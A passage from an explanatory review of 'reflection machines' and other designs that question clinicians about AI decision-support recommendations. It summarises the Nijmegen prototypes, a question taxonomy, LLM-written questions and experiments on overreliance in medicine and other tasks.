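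In the case described earlier, the surgeon saw a 28% prediction for surgery, chose the physical and psychological programme and missed the man's spinal stenosis. The proposed reflection machine would draw its questions from three sources: the weakest evidence for the clinician's decision, the strongest evidence for the alternative, and missing evidence that could have changed the recommendation. Haselager and colleagues do not write out questions for this patient, but they might look like this:

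| Source | In this case | Possible question |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest evidence for the programme | He feels depressed, but a year of pain and being unable to work could explain that | Would you expect his mood to improve if the pain went away? |
| Strongest evidence for surgery | The pain spreads to both legs after 500 metres of walking, and the leg pain goes away with rest | What could explain this pattern? |
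| Missing evidence | He has not had an MRI scan | Could a scan change your decision? |

The machine would use probabilities to choose its questions, favouring observations with a high information gain, which is the average amount by which an observation reduces uncertainty. Suppose the surgeon's information implies a 40% chance of stenosis. The uncertainty is then 0.97 bits, where 1 bit is the uncertainty of a coin toss. A scan that showed for certain whether the patient had stenosis would remove all 0.97 bits. A blood test whose results didn't depend on whether the patient had stenosis would remove none, so the machine would ask about the scan.

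Any of the three questions might have led the surgeon to the diagnosis sooner. But the machine could have asked the second one only if it had information about the man's walking. If it had received only the answers to the tool's questionnaires, and these did not cover how his legs felt after 500 metres, it would have lacked that information, just as the tool did. Somebody would first have had to enter what he told the surgeon.

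If the machine did have this information and could link it to stenosis, it could have recommended a scan. Haselager and colleagues concede that the tool itself would ideally have suggested surgery, but argue that back pain has too many causes, many of them hard to quantify, for any tool to handle every patient. This is a good argument for questions in unusual cases, because a machine can point out that a symptom is unexplained without being able to explain it. The argument is weaker for this patient, because stenosis is a well-known condition with recognisable symptoms, and an old-fashioned IF-THEN alert might have been enough.

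### Who checks the reflection machine?

A clinician who cannot see how the decision support system works may not be able to see how the reflection machine works either. Haselager and colleagues acknowledge that the machine could become a second "black box" and want to keep it simple, although it will always need some medical knowledge. The 2022 prototype is simple enough to inspect, since anyone can look up the weights in its table. The design with three sources would be harder to inspect. So would the method in *Supporting Reflection and Forward-Looking Reasoning With Data-Driven Questions* (Fischer, Schraffenberger and colleagues, 2026), which uses a language model to write the questions.

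The designers' choices also affect the patient. Suppose a surgeon has correctly chosen surgery, and a question about the risks leads them to change their mind. The surgeon made the final decision, but the designers chose which risks the machine would mention. Haselager and colleagues warn that this could create new culpability gaps. They again recommend avoiding complexity, which may help people reconstruct why a question appeared but does not settle who is responsible for a misleading one. A hospital would need to decide who is responsible before it installs the machine, and to check the questions as it would check recommendations.

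Questions can also steer clinicians towards particular answers. The Nijmegen team wants a machine that does not systematically push clinicians towards or away from the system's answer, but admits that the prototype might nudge them towards statistically likely diagnoses. The team sees a possible benefit in this, because likely diagnoses are more often right. But the nudge would make a correct diagnosis less likely for a patient with a rare disease. Hospitals could check for steering by counting how often clinicians change their decision after a question, separately for those who had agreed with the system and those who had not.

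Haselager and colleagues accept that thinking "against" the clinician takes time and effort, and they leave the right balance to further research. The clinician from the earlier example receives 40 recommendations a day, 2% of them wrong. If each question takes 30 seconds, a machine that questions every decision takes up 20 minutes of the clinician's day, or 25 minutes for each wrong recommendation. Questioning only a quarter of the decisions would take five minutes and probably slow down habituation, but if the machine chose that quarter at random, it would miss three quarters of the errors. A selective machine therefore needs some way to tell which decisions are likely to be wrong, and the better it can do this, the more complex it will be.

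### A better process or a better decision?

The Nijmegen team says a reflection machine is primarily meant to improve how people decide, not necessarily how accurate their decisions are. *Falsification Machines* stated the aim more narrowly, as increasing the user's sense of responsibility. The hope is that clinicians who have considered the alternatives can give reasons for their choice, which would bring them closer to meaningful human control. Fischer and colleagues likewise argue that researchers should measure whether such a tool helps people compare options or notice their own assumptions, as well as whether they get the right answer.

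A clinician who approves everything the system suggests without reading it will have a perfect record on a day when the system makes no errors. An accuracy score would not show the problem, but a good measure of the clinician's thinking might.

But the process matters to patients mainly because it affects what happens to them. A man whose stenosis goes untreated gains little from knowing that the surgeon considered his case carefully. People may also report more reflection, or feel more responsible, without catching any more errors. The test therefore has to include accuracy. Haselager and colleagues propose measuring whether the machine reduces overreliance, whether it improves accuracy, efficiency and the patient's wellbeing, and how it affects the clinician's confidence, satisfaction and work.

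In a 1999 study by Friedman and colleagues, which van Eerdt cites, doctors gave the correct diagnosis in 39.5% of cases before they consulted a decision support system and in 45.4% afterwards. They replaced a wrong diagnosis with the right one in about 12% of cases and did the reverse in about 6%. A perfect reflection machine would prevent the harmful changes and keep the helpful ones, raising accuracy to about 51%. One that made doctors distrust every recommendation would prevent both kinds of change, leaving accuracy at 39.5%.

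### What the student experiments tested

Haselager and colleagues cite two student theses from 2021 as preliminary investigations. Van Eerdt's thesis tested the idea on people but did not use the prototype. Participants worked through the two medical and two legal cases in an online questionnaire. In one medical and one legal case, they saw a question that van Eerdt had written in advance for the answer they chose, and they could then change their answer. Of the 42 people who opened the questionnaire, 20 finished it, eight of whom were medical students.

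The main outcome was their "sense of agency", the feeling of being in control of one's actions and their consequences. Participants rated statements such as "I made my diagnosis completely independently" from 1 to 7. On the medical cases, the medical students scored 6.20 with the question and 6.26 without it. They were already near the top of the scale, so there was little room for improvement. None of them changed an answer. The other students felt more in control in the medical case with the question, and two of them changed their diagnosis. (The thesis puts their gain at 0.49 points, although the component scores it reports give 0.23.)

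van Eerdt writes that strictly nothing can be concluded from so few people. A larger group would not have solved every problem, because the case with the question and the case without it were about different illnesses. Any difference in the scores could have come from the illness. The cases also had no correct answers, so the experiment could not have shown whether the questions helped anyone to catch an error.

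*The Effects of Falsification Machines on the Quality of Clinical Decision-Making* (Alhashime, 2021) used a better comparison. Medical students worked with a decision support system that came with either a falsification machine or questions irrelevant to the case. Because they had to answer questions in both conditions, any difference was more likely to come from the content of the questions than from the interruption. Alhashime reports that the falsification machine may have affected the final decisions, and that the students seemed to prefer it and to have more control with it. The sample was again small, and Alhashime advises further research. A third Nijmegen thesis from that year, *Falsification Machines and Meaningful Human Control* (van der Drift, 2021), found only a trend towards more human control.

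## Which questions are worth asking, and what do clinicians think of them?

A question is most likely to help if it concerns something relevant that the clinician has not thought of and can still act on. Such questions are hard to write in advance. When a team from Nijmegen showed five questions to six spine specialists, the specialists generally felt the questions would do little to help them reflect. Some concerned things they already considered, and others things they thought less important.

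### Ten things to ask about

Haselager and colleagues wanted a reflection machine to look for weak evidence, strong evidence for the alternative and missing evidence, but they did not work out the full range of questions it could ask. Four of them later attempted this in *A Taxonomy of Questions for Critical Reflection in Machine-Assisted Decision-Making* (Fischer, Schraffenberger and colleagues, 2025). The paper sorts possible questions into ten types, derived by combining two older lists.

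One list comes from Socratic questioning, a teaching method that uses systematic questions to get students to examine their own reasoning. Richard Paul and Linda Elder's guide for teachers divides thinking into eight elements: purpose, the question at issue, information, interpretation and inference, concepts, assumptions, implications, and point of view. A typical question about assumptions is "What are you taking for granted here?" The guide was written for classrooms, so it doesn't cover how to question a computer's prediction.

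The other list is a bank of more than 50 questions that users commonly ask about AI systems, such as why the system gave a certain prediction and what it would predict if one detail changed. Liao and colleagues compiled it to help designers choose suitable explanations. Nearly all the questions are about the model or its data, which may not be what doctors most need. Someone who worked on clinical decision support told Liao's team that doctors know how to choose treatments and need help with "everything that happens around that decision".

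Fischer and colleagues grouped related entries from the two lists. For example, they linked the Socratic element "information" to both a system's training data and the data about the doctor's current patient. The table gives their ten types, with examples lightly adapted from the paper.

| Type of question | What it is about | Clinical example |
|---|---|---|
| Case information | Whether the patient's data are complete, reliable and understood in context | When was the earlier operation? |
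| Relevance of data | Whether a data point matters for this recommendation | How likely is it that this symptom comes from the suspected condition? |
| Dataset | Whether the data behind the model represent the problem well | Did you consider the patient's body mass index, which the model leaves out? |
| Causal structure of the recommendation | Whether the conclusion follows from the findings | Which findings support the diagnosis, and which contradict it? |
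| Alternatives | Other diagnoses or treatments | Did earlier patients with a similar profile receive a different treatment? |
| The clinician's assumptions and expectations | What the clinician takes for granted | How does the recommendation compare with what you expected? |
| Stakeholder preferences | What the patient and others affected want or need | Would anything keep the patient from resting for several weeks after surgery? |
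| Consequences | What the decision may lead to | What happened to similar patients who had this treatment? |
| Change intervention | Whether a smaller step could make a good result more likely | Could the patient stop smoking before the operation? |
| Model behaviour | The rules and thresholds built into the system | Would you suggest the same treatment if the patient were five years older? |

Several types of question overlap, which Fischer and colleagues don't consider a problem. The differences matter mainly to a designer who has to find the information for a question. For example, a record may contain the number of earlier spinal operations but not when or where on the spine they took place, and only the patient or an old file can supply those details. For a question about the dataset, the designer needs to know whose data it contains. Fischer and colleagues mention heart disease, where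 most of the training data come from men and systems often misdiagnose women. The system could show a question about this whenever a patient differs greatly from the people in the dataset.

Fischer and colleagues turn the types into questions by using Liao's bank in reverse. A designer would normally start from a user's question, such as "Why this prediction?", and pick an explanation technique that answers it. They start from the explanation instead. If it indicates that age counted most, the clinician sees a question about whether age is relevant for this patient. An explanation can also be turned into a question about whether the conclusion follows. MIT Media Lab's *AI Systems that Use Questioning to Improve Critical Thinking* tested this approach on 210 people.

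They also recommend questions that make people analyse, evaluate or create something, three levels of thinking taken from Bloom's taxonomy, a standard classification of learning goals. For example, asking what else could explain the pain requires the doctor to come up with possibilities, whereas "How old is the patient?" only requires a look at the record.

Some of the example questions would suit a hospital's purchasing committee better than a doctor. Fischer and colleagues say that clinicians should not have to assess how well the system performs, because developers and regulators should have tested it beforehand. But their example questions include where the data were collected and how large the sample was. A surgeon can hardly look this up with a patient in the room, but the hospital could check it once before installing the system.

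The taxonomy received little evaluation. One orthopaedic surgeon and one orthopaedic researcher, both already collaborating with the team, looked at an early version and saw no obvious gaps. They discussed it with the team in 30-minute online meetings that nobody recorded or transcribed. Both thought questions could help a doctor who has seen many similar patients that day look at the next one afresh, but they warned that questions should be helpful, not irritating. The surgeon added that a system's output can also set a doctor's expectations.

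Three education researchers, one of whom also teaches primary school, then said the taxonomy would suit teachers who use software to track pupils' progress. At a later presentation, someone said the sample questions were very close to questions teachers already ask themselves. Nobody in either field used the questions to make a decision. The taxonomy can help a designer notice what a set of questions leaves out, but there is no evidence yet on which of the ten question types catch errors.

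### Five questions next to a prediction

In March 2026, Fischer and colleagues described a web-based prototype that uses part of the taxonomy. The prototype copies a decision support system for chronic low back pain that clinicians have used for several years, apparently the Nijmegen tool discussed earlier. It shows five questions, each under its own tab, below the bars for the three treatments.

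| Question, slightly shortened | Information shown with it | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Is the patient's age of 47 relevant here? | The patient is close to a warning threshold of 50, and age correlates with the effect of surgery | Model behaviour |
| When was the earlier surgery, and where on the spine? | Earlier operations reduce the effect of surgery by 15% to 25% | Case information |
| How confident are you about your decision? | A confidence score for the treatment with the highest predicted success | Assumptions |
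| Does the prediction change your initial judgement, and why? | None | Assumptions |
| Could the patient's expected recovery change from "no" to "yes"? | The predicted effectiveness of surgery would rise from 23.40% to 46.32% | Change intervention |

These questions cover only four of the ten types. None is directly about alternative treatments, the patient's preferences or the consequences of the decision, although the taxonomy has a type for each.

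The prototype also differs from the reflection machine in the earlier example of the child with suspected flu, where the doctor entered a diagnosis before seeing a question. Here the questions appear alongside the prediction, before the clinician has made a decision, so they cannot be tailored to that decision. A surgeon would see the same five questions even when about to choose the wrong treatment.

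### Finding the smallest change that matters

The question about expected recovery takes the most calculation. The prototype finds it roughly as follows:

1. It calculates the predictions for all possible combinations of patient features.
2. The clinician selects a treatment and chooses whether its predicted effectiveness should go up or down.
3. The prototype compares the alternatives with the current patient and picks the one that combines the smallest change in the patient's data with the largest change in the prediction.
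4. It shows the difference as a question about whether that change is possible.

In the published example, the patient does not expect to recover, and the predicted effectiveness of surgery is 23.40%. Changing only that answer to "yes" raises the prediction to 46.32%.

Checking every combination is easy when there are few features, since ten yes-or-no answers have only 1,024 combinations. Choosing the best one is harder, because the combination that changes the fewest answers may not have the largest effect. Suppose that changing the patient's expectation adds 23 points, while changing both their expectation and their smoking adds 30. Fischer and colleagues do not explain how the prototype weighs a smaller change against a larger effect.

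The surgeon can see from the result that almost half of the higher figure depends on one questionnaire answer, so it is worth checking that the patient understood the question. The result may also suggest something to try, such as therapy, before anyone considers an operation.

However, the prototype's claim that a change in expectation "would increase" the effectiveness of surgery is too strong. A prediction model built on past patients shows only that those who expected to recover did better. Some of them may have been hopeful because their condition was milder. If so, encouraging a pessimistic patient would raise the predicted effectiveness without improving the result of the operation. It would be safer to ask why the patient does not expect to recover, which might also reveal a symptom that nobody has recorded.

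The method can also suggest impossible changes, such as making the patient younger. Fischer and colleagues acknowledge this in the taxonomy paper but point out that even an impossible change can show the clinician where the system's thresholds are.

### What six spine specialists thought

Fischer and colleagues interviewed the six specialists at work, recorded the conversations and sorted what they said into themes. The specialists already used the original tool, so they were familiar with the predictions and bars.

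The clinicians generally thought the questions would not particularly help them reflect on their own decisions. They already asked about earlier operations as part of their standard reasoning, and they considered the patient's age less important. The paper does not report how many of the six held this view. Fischer and Schraffenberger's poster, *Supporting Decision-Making with Data-Driven Questions* (2026), summarises the finding similarly.

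The specialists did see some uses for the questions:

- They could remind a clinician to check something, especially when concentration drops at the end of the day.
- They could show how the system works, which might keep novices from simply relying on its prediction.
- They could start a conversation with the patient.
- They could draw attention to treatments other than the one with the highest prediction.

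The question about earlier surgery illustrates the point about novices. The system takes earlier operations into account but not how long ago they happened. An experienced surgeon knows that an operation from 20 years ago may hardly matter and can discount its effect on the prediction. A novice might accept the lower figure for surgery without realising that an old operation had lowered it.

The specialists' lukewarm response is a poor guide to whether the questions would prevent errors. Suppose a surgeon forgets to ask about earlier operations once in 50 consultations. The question would be redundant in the other 49, so the surgeon could honestly call it unhelpful even if it prevented a serious mistake in the fiftieth. But after 49 redundant questions, the surgeon may have stopped reading them. Interviews are better at revealing this sort of irritation than at measuring safety.

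The experts' hope that novices would benefit is also only an opinion. It is plausible, since novices are less likely to ask themselves these questions out of habit, but it would need to be tested on novices. The interviews are also limited evidence about the taxonomy as a whole, since the specialists saw only four types of question. They might have responded better to a question about a missing scan than to one about the patient's age.

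From the interviews, Fischer and colleagues derived five traits of an effective question:

- It fits the context.
- It addresses something outside the clinician's standard reasoning.
- The clinician can answer it and act on the answer.
- It comes at the right time.
- It is not too demanding.

"How confident are you about your decision?" is easy to answer but gives the clinician nothing obvious to do. The question about age concerns something nobody can change, although a surgeon could still give age less weight. The question about the earlier operation is more useful, because the patient can usually answer it and the answer may change how much the surgeon trusts the prediction. It doesn't help experts, mainly because they would have asked it anyway.

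Going beyond standard reasoning is probably the hardest trait to achieve in a question. A designer needs to know what clinicians routinely consider, which is why the two orthopaedic advisers recommended asking experts how they reason. Even then, a question that is new to a physician assistant may be obvious to a surgeon. Fischer and colleagues therefore want later versions to adapt to each user, for example to how much the user enjoys thinking hard about a problem.

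This trait also conflicts with another idea of a good question. *Who Thinks First?* (2026) gives a language model strict rules for questioning people writing an essay. The model must not ask whether the writer has considered a specific issue they haven't mentioned, because that would give them part of the argument. By this standard, "Did you consider the patient's body mass index?" is a leading question, and so is almost any question that brings up something a surgeon has overlooked.

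The rule makes sense for an essay, where the ideas are supposed to be the writer's own. In a clinic, it matters more that someone notices the spinal stenosis than that the surgeon thinks of it unaided. But "Could an MRI scan change your decision?" is close to advice if it is meant to point the surgeon to the stenosis.

### Questions written by a language model

The prototype's questions follow templates that the developers wrote in advance. This limits their variety, and a hospital that wanted questions for a different system would need new templates. Fischer and colleagues therefore also propose having a language model write the questions.

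The decision support system makes a prediction, and a technique called LIME estimates how much each feature contributed to it. LIME slightly alters the patient's data many times, records how the prediction changes, and fits a simple model to the results. Each feature gets a positive weight if it supports the prediction and a negative one if it counts against it. Finally, a locally run language model receives the prediction and the features, with instructions to write a question.

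One sample prompt gives the model the treatment most likely to be effective and the features for and against it. It then asks for a concise question about why the clinician would choose this treatment despite the features against it. In the published example, the question is why the clinician would prioritise conservative care (treatment without surgery) given concerns about the patient's expected recovery, an earlier operation and neuromuscular conditions. A different prompt could ask about the most influential feature and whether it is relevant.

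This solves a problem with the 2022 prototype, in which two of the three modules meant to produce specific questions produced none when the clinician agreed with the system. Here the objections come from weak points in the recommendation itself, so a clinician who accepts it can still see a specific challenge.

However, the system has already taken these weak points into account. Suppose it estimates that conservative care has a 60% chance of success, and would have estimated 70% without the earlier operation. If the question reminds a clinician of the operation and they lower the 60% further, they have counted it twice. The reminder helps only if the system gave the operation the wrong weight, for example because it happened 20 years ago. Like the earlier designs, the method also cannot bring up something nobody entered, such as leg pain after a 500-metre walk.

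The weights can be unreliable too. The taxonomy paper warns that different explanation techniques may rank the same features differently, and suggests asking clinicians which feature matters more when this happens. That seems better than hiding the disagreement, although a busy clinician may not welcome the extra question.

The language model also introduced errors of its own. A few of its questions mentioned variables that were not in the patient data, such as haemoglobin levels. A surgeon who read such a question might assume that the system had a worrying blood result. Fischer and colleagues suggest retrieval-augmented generation, which gives the model relevant documents to draw on. A simpler safeguard would be for the software to discard any question that mentions a variable outside the list of features, though this would not catch questions that used real features in a misleading way.

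In 2025, Fischer and colleagues had advised against using language models to write the questions because the results could be irrelevant or unreliable, and recommended that designers write them with experts. The invented variables suggest that this advice was sound. As a compromise, the model could draft questions for experts to approve in advance, but this would lose some of the flexibility that made a language model attractive.

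### Measuring whether people think harder

Researchers usually judge a decision aid by whether people make more correct decisions with it. Fischer and Schraffenberger, in *How to Measure Cognitive Engagement in Machine-Assisted Decision-Making?* (2025), argue that this measure misses how people reach a decision. They consider a decision good if the decision-maker can give their own justified reasons for it. They propose a questionnaire on cognitive engagement, which here means how actively someone analyses information, weighs options and examines their own assumptions.

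The new questionnaire adapts items from seven existing ones, mostly from education and healthcare. For example, a scale on medical students' capacity for reflection includes "I want to know why I do what I do". The adapted item asks whether the system helped the user understand why they are accepting or rejecting the recommendation. Another item, on knowing the advantages and disadvantages of each option, comes from a scale for patients facing surgery. Users would rate each item from "extremely disagree" to "extremely agree".

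A questionnaire item can describe either the decision support system, or DSS ("The DSS helped me to evaluate the recommendation"), or the person ("I evaluated the machine recommendation"). Fischer and Schraffenberger prefer to focus on the system because they want to find out which designs encourage thought. They also see a risk that an overconfident doctor who never looks at the evidence would score well on items about confidence, so the questionnaire needs other items about reflection and alternatives to balance them.

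So far this is a pool of possible items. Developing a scale also involves cutting overlapping items, then testing whether the rest give consistent results and measure what they are supposed to. Fischer and colleagues did not use the pool in the interviews with the spine specialists because they were developing it at the same time.

Even a validated scale could not show by itself that errors had fallen. A surgeon might compare two treatments carefully, examine their assumptions and still accept a wrong prediction. Unaware of the error, they could truthfully agree with almost every item on the scale. Another doctor might reject a dangerous dose at a glance and truthfully report little reflection. Repeated questions about alternatives may also lead users to report that the system made them consider alternatives, whether or not it did.

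Research on other tasks gives further reason for caution. *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026) cites studies in which questions made learners more engaged without helping them learn more. In a diabetes decision task described in *Engaging with AI* (2025), AI-written questions had only a borderline effect on engagement, while letting users enter their own thinking increased it significantly.

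Researchers could avoid self-report by tracking people's eyes. *Measuring Cognitive Engagement with Eye Tracking* (Sankar, Alrefaei and colleagues, 2025) found that gaze and pupil data can both reveal subtle differences in engagement. Fischer and Schraffenberger consider pupil measurement too laborious for wide use. Eye tracking would also share the questionnaire's limitation, since a person can look closely at a screen and still reach the wrong conclusion.

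Fischer and Schraffenberger suggest that the scale could stand in for a direct measure of overreliance. To justify this, someone would have to plant errors in a system's recommendations, have clinicians complete the scale and check whether those who score higher catch more of the errors. If they did, hospitals could compare designs using the scale alone.

This kind of test is difficult to apply to the decisions the Nijmegen team cares about most. The team's questions are meant especially for complex cases with no agreed right answer, where errors are hard to count. On the 2026 poster, Fischer mentions a planned study that still lacked a suitable decision task. By March 2026 the team had submitted two longer manuscripts, one on the interviews and one on the language-model method. Neither appears to have been published by early December.

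## Do designs that make clinicians think reduce errors?

Some designs make people less likely to accept a wrong recommendation, but few experiments have found that they make decisions more accurate overall. One reason is that people who become more sceptical of a system may also reject more of its correct advice. Many of the best results come from people outside medicine, who were choosing ingredients for a meal or writing an essay. Only the small student experiments described earlier have tested the reflection machine itself, so the evidence for it comes largely from related designs.

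### Explaining the recommendation

Researchers first hoped that explanations would prevent overreliance by letting clinicians see how a system reached its answer, notice faulty reasoning, and reject only the answers that depended on it. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, point out that this assumes people will study every explanation. They argue that people instead form a general impression of the system's competence, and that the mere presence of an explanation can improve that impression.

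A large trial by Jabbour and colleagues, published in JAMA in 2023, tested AI explanations on clinicians. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants read written cases of acute respiratory failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. They assessed some cases without help and six with an AI model's ratings. In three of those six, the model was deliberately biased. One biased model rated pneumonia as highly likely in any patient aged 80 or over.

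Half of the clinicians also saw a heatmap highlighting the areas of the chest X-ray that had influenced the rating. With a biased model, the heatmap might highlight low bone density, which is common in old age and has nothing to do with pneumonia. The table shows how much accuracy changed from the 73% that clinicians reached without AI.

| AI model | Rating only | Rating with heatmap |
|---|---|---|
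| Normal | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The heatmaps recovered only about 2 of the 11 points lost with the biased models, and even that could be chance (the 95% confidence interval runs from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better). The result is also consistent with a moderate benefit. But to benefit, a clinician would have had to notice that the highlighted area was bone, guess that the model was using bone density as a sign of age, and conclude that the rating was worthless.

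Language models can produce explanations in ordinary sentences, which ought to be easier to check than a heatmap. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 real cases, each with a short description and at least one scan. One group worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's output in one of three formats: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with a brief justification for each, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

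| Format | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI | How often they followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 75% | 5.0 points (not significant) | 25% to 31% |
| List of five | 65% for the first on the list | 2.5 points (not significant) | 63% to 80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

(The ranges in the last column depend on whether the explanation was also wrong.)

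Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helped the radiologists spot the model's errors. The last column gives little support for this, because radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with the reasoning as with a bare diagnosis. The model was also right more often when it reasoned step by step, which would have raised the radiologists' accuracy even if they had skipped the reasoning. The step-by-step format still did better after the researchers adjusted for the model's correctness. But when they looked only at cases that all three formats got right or all three got wrong, the reasoning had no significant effect. This analysis is stricter, though it leaves out the cases where AI help made the most difference.

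The list of diagnoses did worst at preventing overreliance, although doctors are taught to consider several diagnoses. In three of the 20 cases, the right answer was on GPT-4's list but not at the top. Yet when the first diagnosis was wrong, most radiologists gave it as their answer. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, so people stop thinking of other possibilities. The radiologists rated all the formats about equally helpful.

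*AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, cites five experiments that may explain these mixed results. Among the 731 participants, explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem. A doctor can check a recommended dose in seconds if the explanation names the kidney result behind it, but checking an AI's reading of a chest X-ray requires reading the X-ray. Greengrass adds that clinicians may have little chance to check an explanation during an urgent procedure.

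### Making people wait, ask or answer first

In an experiment with 199 members of the public, Buçinca and colleagues tested whether cognitive forcing would make people study an AI's explanations more carefully. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, and chose a lower-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI made suggestions and misidentified the ingredient in a quarter of the scored questions.

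In the experiment's three forcing designs, participants had to click a button to see the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or give their own answer first and then decide whether to change it. The comparison groups saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately.

| Choice of ingredient | No AI | Explanation | Explanation with forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
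| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Correct overall | 42% | 56% | 57% |

The forcing designs cut overreliance by a quarter, but people without AI still did far better on the questions that the AI got wrong. Overall accuracy hardly changed, so participants in the forcing groups must have done slightly worse when the AI was right. By a rough calculation from these figures, their accuracy on those questions fell about five percentage points, from 72% to 67%. This smaller loss, on three quarters of the questions, mostly offset the gain on the quarter that the AI got wrong.

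The three forcing designs worked about equally well. Participants found them more complex than plain explanations but, on average, did not like them significantly less. However, the more participants liked or trusted a design, the worse they tended to do when the AI was wrong. Buçinca and colleagues therefore report a trade-off: the most effective designs were the least popular.

Forcing also helped some people more than others. When the AI was wrong, participants who enjoy mental effort raised their share of fully correct answers (the right ingredient and the best replacement) from 2% to 11%. For the rest, the rise from 3% to 6% could have been due to chance. Doctors may well enjoy mental effort more than the average person, but they probably enjoy it less at the end of a night shift.

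The results for clinical decisions are less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* cites an experiment with 373 participants on psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Three forcing designs did not reduce the bias that AI recommendations introduced, particularly among people who do not enjoy mental effort. Answering first did not improve accuracy in the heart-sound experiment either.

### Should the clinician or the AI answer first?

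An experiment on veterinary radiologists suggests one reason why answering first may achieve so little. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) asked 19 radiologists to check 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings, with help from a real AI tool. Eleven saw the tool's output straight away, and the other eight saw it only after recording provisional answers.

The eight who answered first agreed with the AI slightly less, whether or not it was right. On the findings that experts were least likely to dispute, those who answered first were correct 66% of the time when the AI was wrong, compared with 62% for the group that saw its output immediately. When the AI was right, the figures were 94% and 96%. Because the AI was usually right, answering first did not improve accuracy across all findings, which was 90% for those who answered first and 91% for the others. With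 so few participants, these differences could easily be due to chance.

Once they had answered, the eight radiologists revised only 70 of 10,560 answers, although they had initially disagreed with the AI on roughly 1,400. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely than the other group to want a colleague's opinion. Answering first may therefore protect people from bad advice partly by making them less open to any advice. Both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image, so answering first took no extra time, but those who did so found the AI less useful.

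Seeing the AI's flags before answering made the least difference for findings that needed urgent care. When the AI flagged one of these, 67% of the radiologists' answers agreed with it if they saw the flag immediately, and 65% if they answered first. For less urgent findings, the figures were 76% and 65%. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that the radiologists may have put more effort into the urgent findings.

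Physicians revised their answers more readily in a trial where a language model commented on their reasoning. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), Everett, Bunning and colleagues gave 70 American physicians up to six written cases and a customised version of GPT-4. One group could see the model's diagnoses and suggested next steps before giving their own. The other group answered first using ordinary references, then consulted the model. In both groups, the system could also show where the physician's analysis and its own agreed and disagreed, and criticise each diagnosis.

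| | Average score | Average time per case |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians' first answers, without AI | 75% | – |
| Physician answers first, then AI | 82% | 688 seconds |
| AI answers first | 85% | 631 seconds |
| AI alone | 87% | – |

The overall difference between the two orders could be due to chance. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, physicians who saw the AI's answer first scored 8.9 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16). The difference in time became statistically significant only when the researchers excluded six physicians who had not followed the instructions. Satisfaction was high, and at least 95% of each group said they would use the tool in their daily work.

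This is good evidence that a capable model can improve physicians' answers, but weaker evidence about oversight. The researchers planted no errors, and the model scored higher than the physicians did alone, so deferring to it would usually have improved their answers. Among physicians who answered first, scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 36% of cases after they consulted the model and fell in 8%. Some of the improvement could also have come from looking at the case a second time, because the 75% is the same physicians' score before they consulted the model.

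An earlier study used the same cases with an ordinary version of GPT-4 and found no significant benefit for physicians. Everett and colleagues credit the new design for the difference. That is plausible, but the two groups of physicians also differed. In the earlier study, 32% had never used generative AI, compared with 8% in the later one.

### Arguing both sides

Another approach is to withhold the recommendation. Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, proposes software that gives evidence for and against the possibilities a person is considering. For the child with suspected flu, the screen might list tiredness as evidence for flu and the lack of fever as evidence against it, then list the evidence for and against stress. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) describes a working example for skin cancer that shows the user evidence for and against different diagnoses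 of an image.

Such a display avoids anchoring the doctor on one answer, but it works only if the doctor weighs the evidence. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) tested the approach and found that it did not improve people's decisions. Participants engaged only superficially with the arguments on either side, much as people seem to do with explanations.

Supporters of the idea do not recommend it for everything. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) acknowledges that it takes more mental effort than a simple recommendation, and describes it as better suited to important decisions that people have time to consider. Miller accepts that recommendations may work best when people have to make large numbers of decisions. A specialist meeting about one difficult patient would therefore be a better place to try it than a ward where each clinician receives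 40 recommendations a day.

In the MIT Media Lab experiment with 210 people mentioned earlier, participants judged the logic of statements more accurately when the AI phrased its explanation as a question than when it told them the reason. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) cites the experiment, which Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues reported in 2023. The result is encouraging for reflection machines, but the task was much simpler than a diagnosis. People can often tell from a statement alone whether its conclusion follows, whereas a doctor needs medical knowledge to judge whether the absence of fever rules out flu.

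Unlike a reflection machine, a machine devil's advocate would itself argue against whatever the clinician had decided. If clinicians are right nine times in ten, an advocate that always objects will argue against a correct decision nine times in ten. It could prevent overreliance and still do harm by talking clinicians out of good decisions.

The criticism in Everett and colleagues' system comes close to this design, but the model's output tended to follow the physicians' ideas despite instructions to disregard them. In a sample of 58 cases, the model's own list included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses in 48% of cases when the physician answered first, compared with 3% when the AI answered first. The system also failed to display the comparison of the two analyses in a tenth of the cases where the physician answered first.

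A devil's advocate needs the clinician's decision to argue against it, so designers cannot solve this problem by hiding the decision entirely. They could have one model analyse the case without the decision, then compare its analysis with the decision in a separate step. The same precaution would make sense for a reflection machine that uses a language model to write its questions.

### Reflection without a machine

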